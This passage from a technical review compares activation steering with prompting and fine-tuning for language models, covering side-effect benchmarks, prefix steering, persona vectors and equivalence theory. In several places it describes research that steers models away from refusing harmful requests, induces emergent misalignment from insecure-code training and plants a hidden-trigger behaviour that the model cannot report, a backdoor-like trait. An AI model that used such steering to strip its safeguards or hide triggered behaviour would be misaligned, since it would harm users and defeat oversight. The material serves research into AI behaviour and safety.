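In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues drew these curves for 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. They used AxBench's concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and measured the effect by the concept rating, which runs from 0 to 2. They ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts to save computation.

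The study measured eleven side effects. A language model rated the relevance and fluency of each answer. Standard tests covered general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics problems, truthfulness and strict instruction following. Two more measures covered social bias, and the last two were the share of harmful requests the tested model complied with and the share of harmless ones it refused. The study divided each loss by the range of its measure, so that a rating from 0 to 2 and a percentage count equally, and then averaged the eleven results.

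On both models, no activation steering method had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than a prompt that a language model had written for each concept. A-PSR, which is designed to imitate the effect of a prompt, learns a steering vector at every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, more than the prompt did, but its average side effects, 0.11 and 0.12, were also larger than the prompt's. Vectors computed without training, such as the difference in means, generally had worse trade-offs than trained ones.

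The table shows results for 50 text concepts on the 9B model, with each method tested at one strength. Losses are drops from the unsteered model's rating, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column averages over requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
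| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Three methods raised the concept rating by about 1.4, so their side effects can be compared directly. Relevance fell by 0.20 with A-PSR, 0.51 with the fixed prompt and 0.66 with the RePS vector. The fixed prompt instructs the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, and the model apparently did so. The side effects of prompting therefore vary widely, and a good steering method can reduce relevance less than a crude prompt does.

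The prompt written for each concept scored better than LoRA in every column. LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar effects, except that full fine-tuning reduced relevance in English by nearly three times as much. This comparison is rough because the results for the two methods cover different numbers of concepts.

In languages other than that of the training examples, most methods produced the concept about as often, but their answers were less relevant to the request. LoRA's loss of relevance rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Tests in the training language alone can therefore miss much of the harm.

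To check whether the result depended on equal weighting, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. When every set of weights was equally likely, the written prompt remained undominated in 99.8 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 99.9 per cent on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this fell to 88.6 and 92.1 per cent. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt outright.

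At low strengths, some steering vectors improved scores on other tasks. On the smaller model, some raised accuracy on general knowledge questions, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vectors' concepts overlap with the abilities being tested. But if the researchers chose these vectors because they had scored well, some of the gains were probably luck, and a lucky gain would also tend to vanish when the vector was reversed. Testing the same vectors on new questions would help show whether the gains were real.

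### What an average can hide

An average side effect of 0.12 over eleven measures could mean a fall of 12 points on every measure, or the complete loss of one ability and a fall of about 3 points on each of the others. Improvements also offset losses, because the average keeps the sign of each change.

When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each side effect, the rankings for the 9B model mostly agreed. The exception was the ranking on refusal of harmless requests, which correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the others. A method could therefore score well on knowledge and mathematics but still make a model refuse harmless requests.

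Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such failures with 18 datasets on safety and reasoning. They steered three chat models of 2 to 8 billion weights with five methods, towards fewer refusals, fewer hallucinations or less social bias, and measured what else changed. Their score for the intended change is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

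effectiveness = average of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so it counts as 0.5. For everything else, they use

entanglement = √(average of (steered − unsteered)²)

If one score rises by 0.2 and another falls by 0.2, the entanglement is 0.2, whereas a signed average would be zero. Squaring also gives large changes more weight. But the measure doesn't distinguish harm from improvement, and it can obscure a large drop on one dataset, since a change of 0.4 on one dataset and none on three others gives the same result as changes of 0.2 on all four.

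Among the individual results, social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery and not favouring particular brands, were the most fragile and worsened by up to 76 per cent. Removing refusals often damaged judgments about everyday morality, by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25 per cent to the right on one model and 28 per cent to the left on another. These are the largest changes among 75 combinations of model, method and target, so typical side effects must be smaller. But they show that a vector can change a behaviour with no obvious link to its target, and that the direction of the change can depend on the model.

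As a simple safeguard, the standard procedure rejects any setting that changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Substantial side effects remained, so small changes on ordinary text evidently don't guarantee small changes elsewhere.

SteeringSafety doesn't include prompting or fine-tuning, so it can't show that steering is worse than either. Siu and colleagues do cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened safety and fairness, and training on human feedback increased sycophancy. Their refusal results also come from steering models away from refusing, which is more an attack than a safety measure. They did this because steering towards refusal is known to make models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests.

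*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer et al., 2026) describes a similar trade-off between behaviour and ability when steering individual features.

No fixed set of tests can rule out a narrow failure, since a model might lose an ability that none of them measures. For example, the mathematics problems that Yang and colleagues used all come from the dataset's easiest level, so a method that damaged only harder reasoning could pass.

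### Steering only the prompt

Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token, including those the model has just written. Each addition can disturb the text, which then becomes input for the next token. A prompt acts only at the start, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* describes a vector that also acts only there, changing just the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt. As with LoReFT, the effect reaches the reply through the edited prompt tokens.

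The researchers train the vector v and its strength α together, so nobody has to search for a strength for each new concept. This is delicate, because one training step changes the product αv by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

If v or α learns much faster than the other, it does nearly all the learning, and if both learn too fast, their product diverges. The optimiser changes each number by roughly its learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The researchers derive from this that the two learning rates should be inversely related. They make the rate for v proportional to 1/√n and the rate for α proportional to √n, where n is the layer's width. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the rate for v and doubles the rate for α. The rates still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model.

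The table compares the prompt-only vector with prompting and with a vector that acts on every token. The researchers trained both vectors on pairs of replies, using the half of the RePS objective that promotes a concept. "Knowledge" and "arithmetic" are the percentages of correct answers on shortened versions of two standard tests, MMLU and GSM8K. The last column shows the AxBench score for the answers to the arithmetic problems, whose prompts are about 1,000 tokens long.

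| Model and method | AxBench score | Knowledge | Arithmetic | AxBench score, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no change | – | 54.0 | 79.0 | – |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 53.7 | 61.0 | 1.03 |
| Vector on every token | 0.769 | 37.8 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no change | – | 74.0 | 93.0 | – |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 62.1 | 88.6 | 1.33 |
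| Vector on every token | 0.886 | 41.3 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.905 | 56.2 | 66.8 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no change | – | 74.0 | 97.0 | – |
| Prompting | 1.060 | 63.8 | 93.4 | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 0.982 | 39.2 | 6.9 | 0.90 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 1.102 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 1.08 |

Steering every token almost eliminated the ability of all three models to do arithmetic, but AxBench scores did not reflect this loss. On the 2B model, the vector scored higher than prompting on AxBench, while the model's arithmetic score fell from 79.0 to 5.6 per cent.

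Limiting the vector to four tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. On the Gemma models, it also weakened the concept in the long arithmetic prompts, where four tokens are a tiny part of the input, so part of the improvement in that test comes from weaker steering. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector did better on both accuracy and concept expression, so weaker steering does not explain the gain. Prompting preserved more ability than either vector on every test and also expressed the concept best on the arithmetic problems.

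Steering every token did have the advantage of being the hardest method to override when requests also told the model to avoid the concept, while prompting was the easiest. The constant steering that ruins arithmetic also keeps the concept in the output. Reducing the vector to 80 or 50 per cent of its strength did not remove this trade-off between resistance and ability, but the prompt-only vector gave a better balance.

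### Steering a single token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, reduce the intervention further with prefix steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or a few tokens. The method doesn't train a new vector, and most tests use the ordinary difference-in-means vector.

They begin with how an attention head reads earlier text. The head gives each earlier token a weight a and a value v, and outputs the weighted average:

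output = Σ(a·v) / Σa

Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and someone adds a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute a weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20. A single token with weight 4 and value 5 would contribute the same. Steering can in principle give the last token that weight and value, because changing its activation changes both.

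Zhu and Zhu prove that such a change exists for a single head under certain conditions, with the other activations held fixed. But the match is exact only for some later tokens. If another token gave the two original tokens weights of 1 and 1, the substitute would no longer match them. In their tests on OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow as they added more prompt tokens or steered more positions.

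This result is a reason to try prefix steering but doesn't prove that it works over a whole reply, so they tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The targets were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. They measured ability by accuracy on a hard general knowledge test or, for the formatting tasks, on the mathematics problems.

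Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more ability. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering controlled refusals and plain-text answers more strongly than prompting did. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so a prompt for plain text has to overcome that tendency. If so, steering is most useful when an instruction conflicts with what the model already tends to do.

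In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed without further steering. This resembles the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues, which worked largely by changing the first word. The formatting tasks suggest that more than the first word can be involved, because the answer comes after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the later effect comes from the altered activations or from the words already written.

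The choice of strengths may explain some of full steering's disadvantage. For ordinary additive steering, the researchers tried only four strengths, each ten times the previous one. A vector added hundreds of times probably needs finer adjustment than one added once, so a strength between two of these might have worked better for full steering. The researchers chose the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's ability on 50 tuning examples. A model that started at 60 per cent accuracy could therefore fall to 48 per cent and still qualify. The refusal test used only harmful requests, so it wouldn't show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

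The two studies of early steering seem to disagree about ordinary vectors. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* warns that vectors made for steering every token, including the difference in means, do not transfer directly to steering only a few prompt tokens. Zhu and Zhu used them this way with some success. The most likely explanation is that the studies chose different targets. Politeness and refusal are broad tendencies that an opening can set for the whole reply, while the concepts in AxBench are specific topics that the model would otherwise not mention.

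### Steering during fine-tuning

Another way to limit the damage is to steer the model only during training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data that gives them an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. They added the vector for that trait during training and removed it afterwards.

Adding to a model's activation for sycophancy during fine-tuning can keep the training from making the model more sycophantic. Suppose the training examples are easiest to reproduce when this activation is 2 instead of 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 2. If a program already adds 2 during training, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights in that direction. When the program stops, the activation returns to 0.

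The alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the model runs. If the fine-tuned model has an activation of 2 along the vector on some inputs and 0 on others, subtracting 2 corrects the first group but pushes the second to −2, a value the model may never have produced. Chen and colleagues found that steering after fine-tuning reduced the unwanted traits but lowered general knowledge scores, while steering during fine-tuning limited the traits with less loss of ability. Steering during fine-tuning requires access to the training run and a vector for the trait in advance, so it can't help with a side effect that nobody has anticipated.

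### Running costs

Steering adds very little computation per token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* estimates the amount for Llama 2 7B with a 20-token question and a 128-token reply. Producing one token takes about 13 billion operations, and adding an already scaled vector at one layer takes 4,096 more. These figures are calculated operation counts, not measured times. Restricting the vector to four prompt tokens cuts the number of additions by a factor of 37, but this saves far too little computation to matter.

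A 100-token steering prompt takes more computation. Each generated token has to attend to the extra text, which adds about 0.4 per cent to the computation per token. Most of the increase comes earlier, when the model reads 120 tokens instead of 20. The paper lists this overhead as 83.57 per cent, but that figure is close to the steering prompt's share of the new total for reading. The paper's formulas imply that reading takes about six times as much computation, and that the whole exchange takes about two thirds more. A service that puts the same instruction before every request could avoid most of this increase by storing and reusing the instruction's activations.

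Searching for a steering strength also takes computation. AxBench tests 14 strengths on ten requests, which requires 140 replies per concept. By the same formulas, this takes about as much computation as the steering prompt adds over 200 exchanges, not counting the judge or the training of the vector. For a concept that few people will request, the prompt probably takes less computation overall. Training the vector and its strength together removes this search, but some adaptive methods that Zhu and Zhu tested add computation each time the model is used. One compares the model's predictions with and without steering at every step, which takes extra runs of the model for each token.

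The methods also need different amounts of data. Yang and colleagues repeated part of their test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144. On the 9B model, A-PSR still raised the overall AxBench-style score by 0.91 and LoReFT by 0.59, but the difference in means raised it by 0.21 and LoRA by only 0.09. LoRA may have done badly partly because a smaller training set means fewer updates for the same number of passes. The written prompt, which needs no training examples, raised the score by 1.06.

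## Theory and internal measurements: whether the methods make the same change

A steered, a prompted and a fine-tuned model can give similar answers but have different side effects, so similar answers don't prove that the models changed in the same way internally. Mathematical results show when one method can replace another. Their equations are exact, but some apply to fewer inputs than they seem to. Several teams have also compared the changed activations directly.

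### What can be proved

Adding a constant vector is the same as changing a bias term. If a layer computes h from its input x, then

h = Wx + b

h + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The second line describes the same layer with a new bias, b + αv. This holds for every x, so activation steering and weight editing are the same intervention here. But the equivalence requires adding the same αv at every token. A fixed bias can't reproduce steering that applies only to the prompt or stops after a few tokens. The equivalence also doesn't cover the maze agent's cheese vector, because that vector has a separate number for every activation in the layer, while an ordinary convolutional layer has only one bias per channel.

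A prompt is harder to rewrite as a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, do this for a transformer block, in which an attention layer passes its output to an MLP. Let W be the first matrix in the MLP. At a given token, let a be the attention output without the prompt and a′ the output with it. The new matrix has to turn a into what W would have made of a′:

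(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This change has rank 1, and the formula requires only that a is not zero. In a full transformer, skip connections also carry each layer's input past the layer, so the prompt corresponds to a rank-1 weight change plus a bias change. Dherin and colleagues compare the weight change to a knowledge edit and the bias change to a steering vector. The weight change closely resembles a knowledge edit because ROME's formula becomes the one above if C is the identity matrix, a is the key and Wa′ is the new value.

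For example, suppose W is the identity matrix and the prompt changes the attention output at one token from (2, 0) to (2, 1). Then ΔW has a single non-zero entry, 0.5, and W + ΔW turns (2, 0) into (2, 1). If the prompt changes (0, 2) to (0, 3) at another token, that token needs a different update, because adding the same ΔW leaves (0, 2) unchanged. The formula depends on the input because a and a′ belong to one token in one request. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no fixed weight change can reproduce a prompt exactly.

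The formula also doesn't show that prompting and fine-tuning change a model in similar ways. For any non-zero a and any desired output, some rank-1 change to the weights produces that output, so the result holds even for an untrained network and a meaningless prompt.

Their experiments are better evidence of a similarity. They trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error in similar ways, and the weight changes from fine-tuning pointed in much the same direction as those calculated from the prompt. They also fitted one fixed update, which they call a "thought patch", to up to 100 queries at once. On 100 new queries, the patched model's output came closer to the prompted model's as the number of fitted queries grew.

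Linear regression is a favourable case because one rule answers every query, whereas a prompt for a language model may need to affect different tokens quite differently. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to other token positions and later blocks, but leaves its application to models trained on language to future work.

### When fine-tuning adds almost the same vector every time

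LoRA adds BAx, which depends on the input x. But if all inputs have a large part in common, BAx may hardly vary. For the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), a LoRA with A = (0.1, 0) adds B both times, as a steering vector equal to B would.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning that leads Gemma 3 12B to conclusions its training examples never state. For instance, a model trained on choices between safe and risky options may describe itself as a risk-taker, and a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may be able to name the city.

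Researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA on one layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The cosine similarity between any two of these vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1, although a rank-64 LoRA could have used 64 independent directions.

The absolute cosine ignores sign and length, so this shows only that the vectors lie along one line. To test whether a constant vector would be enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the LoRA with an average of the vectors it had added. When the task was to learn a hidden mathematical function, the averaged vector worked in early layers, but it gave more variable results than the LoRA and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger. For the city and function tasks,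 however, the researchers added the vector only at the codename, so that change was not constant across tokens.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to write insecure code or to play a game in which they get someone to say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

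| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The extracted vector reached between 89 and 100 per cent of the LoRA's score. But a rank-1 LoRA always adds some multiple of a single vector, B, so the experiment tests only whether that multiple can stay constant. The scores also come from questions about the behaviour, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code, so they don't show whether the steered model would write insecure code.

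Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated requests. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over 6,000 coding requests. Adding the resulting vectors to the original model made it give harmful answers to many kinds of request unrelated to code.

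The vectors reproduced the fine-tuned model's general tendency but not its exact behavior. Overall, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model, included less irrelevant code, and complied with some requests that the fine-tuned model refused. One likely reason is that Cao and colleagues used a steering strength of 3, whereas a strength of 1 would copy the average change. Averaging also removes whatever fine-tuning did differently on different requests.

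A constant vector probably captures a general disposition better than it captures a skill. LoRA usually did better than steering vectors on mathematics problems, which Sinii and colleagues attribute to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the activations.

Even a constant vector can have different effects on different inputs. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They always added it at the last token, yet the model behaved as trained on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, so it has no effect when the trigger is missing. Neither this model nor the one trained with LoRA could report that it had a trigger.

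### Copying a prompt's effect on activations

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measure how a prompt changes a language model's activations. They have the model answer a question with an added instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They then run the model over that answer with and without the instruction, and subtract one run's activations from the other's at each token. The answer's text is the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the instruction.

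The difference the prompt made to the activations varied greatly from token to token. It was large at sentence boundaries and where the answer could turn towards or away from the trait, and close to zero at many other tokens. A fixed steering vector adds the same change at every token, so it will be too strong in some places and too weak in others.

Heyman and Vandeputte designed a steering module that keeps one direction v but calculates the strength from each activation:

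h → h + α max(0, w · h + c) v

Training determines w, c and v. If w = (1, 0) and c = −1, the module adds 2αv to the activation (3, 2) and nothing to (0.5, 2). One version acts at a single layer, and the other, the A-PSR method from the side-effect tests, acts at every layer. The researchers trained each version either to reproduce the prompted model's activations or to make the prompted model's answers more probable. For the trait tests, they kept only training answers in which the prompt had worked, so the module could in principle do better than the prompt.

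The first three columns of the table give the average strength of evil, sycophancy and hallucination on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted the steering strength so that the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The last two columns give AxBench scores at layer 20. The methods in the four rows between the difference in means and the prompt are trained to reproduce the prompted activations.

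| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
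| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

When steering was applied at one layer, varying its strength from token to token raised the trait scores by 9 to 25 points. Steering every layer raised them more, and fixed vectors then did almost as well as the full module. Ordinary steering therefore falls short on these traits more because it acts at one layer than because it uses the same strength at every token.

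The full module scored higher than the prompt in every column, though some leads were small. On the 2B model, it scored higher on AxBench but gave less relevant answers, which fits the side effects that Yang and colleagues measured.

Varying the strength mattered much more for instructions about format. With a fixed vector at one layer, four models followed 11 to 19 per cent of such instructions, compared with 55 to 66 per cent with the module at one layer and 62 to 86 per cent with the prompt. For several kinds of format instruction, training barely brought the module's activations closer to the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction can't represent what the prompt does in these cases.

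They also measured how closely each method copied the prompt inside the model:

error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

Each Δ is the change in the activation at one token. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and an error of 1 means the copy is no better than leaving the model unchanged. If the prompt changes an activation by (0.5, 0) and a fixed vector changes it by (3, 0), the error is 5.

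For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, steering at one layer gave errors above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers, so the later layers corrected part of the mismatch. From layer 10 onwards, the module that acts at every layer had a smaller error than a reworded prompt for the same trait. Part of this advantage may come from averaging, because the module learned from five instructions for each trait, and the average of five points tends to be closer to each of them than they are to one another. The comparison also used text written by the prompted model, and the activations might differ more once the steered model writes its own answer.

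### Examples and steering as shifts in the same belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect the two methods through behaviour instead of activations. They describe a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona, and infer that belief from the probability of answers that fit the concept. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence adds to the log odds that someone starts with. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the starting odds. In this report's notation, their model is

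log odds = b + sα + γNᶜ

Here b is the log odds without any intervention, α is the steering strength, s is the effect of one unit of strength, and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and c determine how evidence accumulates, and a value of c below 1 means each further example adds less than the one before. The probability of an answer that fits the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

Suppose b = −6, s = 2, γ = 1 and c = 0.5. Without steering, the probability reaches one half after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. A steering strength of 1 adds 2 to the log odds, so 16 examples are enough. A strength of −1 raises the number to 64.

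The model predicts that the probability will follow an S-shaped curve as Nᶜ grows, and another as the steering strength grows. Because the two effects add, it should also be possible to calculate, for any steering strength, the number of examples at which the persona takes over.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 example answers in character and was then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. They steered it with difference-in-means vectors and fitted the four constants separately for each persona. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona took over. The predictions were about as good on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama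 3.1 70B, although the correlation for the takeover point fell to 0.91 on Qwen.

A formula that fits this closely with only four constants is useful for anyone who wants to combine examples with steering. However, the correlations are a fairly lenient test, because many of the probabilities are close to 1, most of the omitted strengths lie between strengths that the researchers used for fitting, and the formula predicts an average over many prompts. The test also doesn't measure how well the formula would predict a longer answer.

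The formula also works only over a limited range of steering strengths. For the darker personas, the S-shaped curve held between about −3 and 3. Outside that range, the answers drifted towards chance, even after many examples. Adding examples, by contrast, made the probability level off. A strong vector can therefore damage the model in a way that adding examples did not.

A good fit doesn't show that examples and steering share a mechanism, because any two influences that add to the log odds of the same answer would fit the formula, even if they acted through different parts of the network. One exploratory result suggests that the mechanisms differ. When Bigelow and colleagues computed a steering vector with an example already in the prompt, it pointed in a noticeably different direction from the usual vector, and it had a weaker effect even after they scaled it to the same length. They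 have no explanation for this yet.

### Why equivalent equations can describe different changes

An exact equivalence can be limited in scope. For the maze agent, subtracting the cheese vector is guaranteed to match removing the cheese from the picture only at the starting square. Similarly, Dherin and colleagues' formula is guaranteed to match a prompt only at the token used to compute it.

Matching more inputs doesn't remove the problem. A matrix that takes 4,000 numbers as input can map 4,000 linearly independent activations to any outputs we choose. A weight change could therefore exactly reproduce the effect of a prompt or another fine-tuned model at all of those activations and still behave differently on a new input.

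Defenders of a unified account can reply that the methods need to match only approximately, on the kinds of input a model will meet. Some evidence supports this. The thought patch worked on new queries, and Wang and colleagues' LoRA added vectors along the same line on an unrelated passage. This is a good reason to expect similar results from different methods when the aim is one broad tendency, but a weaker one when the aim is a new goal. An agent has to take account of both its goal and whatever obstacles it meets, so the right change to its activations may differ at each step.

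### Telling an edited model from a retrained one

Researchers could test this directly by running the original, edited and retrained models on the same inputs and subtracting the original's activations from those of the other two. They could then apply Heyman and Vandeputte's error measure to the two sets of changes. As in the experiment proposed for the maze agent, the differences among several retrained models would serve as the baseline. The inputs should include situations that neither the edit nor the training covered.

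Steering vectors that point in different directions can produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors for the same hidden function from different random starting points, and the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. To tell whether two methods make the same change, researchers therefore need to test what each change does as well as compare directions.

One such test applies the original model's steering vector to a fine-tuned model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that became broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. An honesty vector computed from the original model still made it more honest and less misaligned. This does not prove, as the paper claims, that fine-tuning left the honesty direction unrotated. If the direction had rotated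 by 45 degrees, the original vector would still have 71 per cent of its length along the new direction, which might be enough for it to work. Computing the vector separately in both models and measuring the angle between the two would show whether the direction had rotated.

Another test swaps parts between models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

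Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent for the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent for the sports one. When they instead replaced the outputs of random heads in the same layers, the shares averaged 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 per cent. Moving the three shared heads' outputs from one copy to another recovered on average between 59 and 119 per cent of those heads' effect on the preference between two fixed answers.

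These tests used only nine prompts, and all three copies had the same starting model and almost the same training, so some similarity is unsurprising. But the method would work well for comparing an edited model with a retrained one. If the retrained model's new behaviour depends on certain heads, researchers could copy those heads' outputs into the edited model and check whether its behaviour stays the same on inputs where the two models agreed. They could also restore those heads' original outputs in both models. If this removed the new behaviour from only one model, the two would depend on different parts of the network.

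The maze agent allows an even simpler check. Editing channel 55 often sends the original agent to a chosen square. Researchers could repeat this edit in several agents retrained to ignore cheese and in an agent with the cheese vector subtracted, applying the edit after the subtraction. If the subtraction only hides the cheese, that last agent should still go to the chosen square. The retrained agents should not, if training has removed their response to cheese. The researchers would first have to confirm that channel 55 still tracks cheese in the retrained agents, because further training could have moved that information to another channel.
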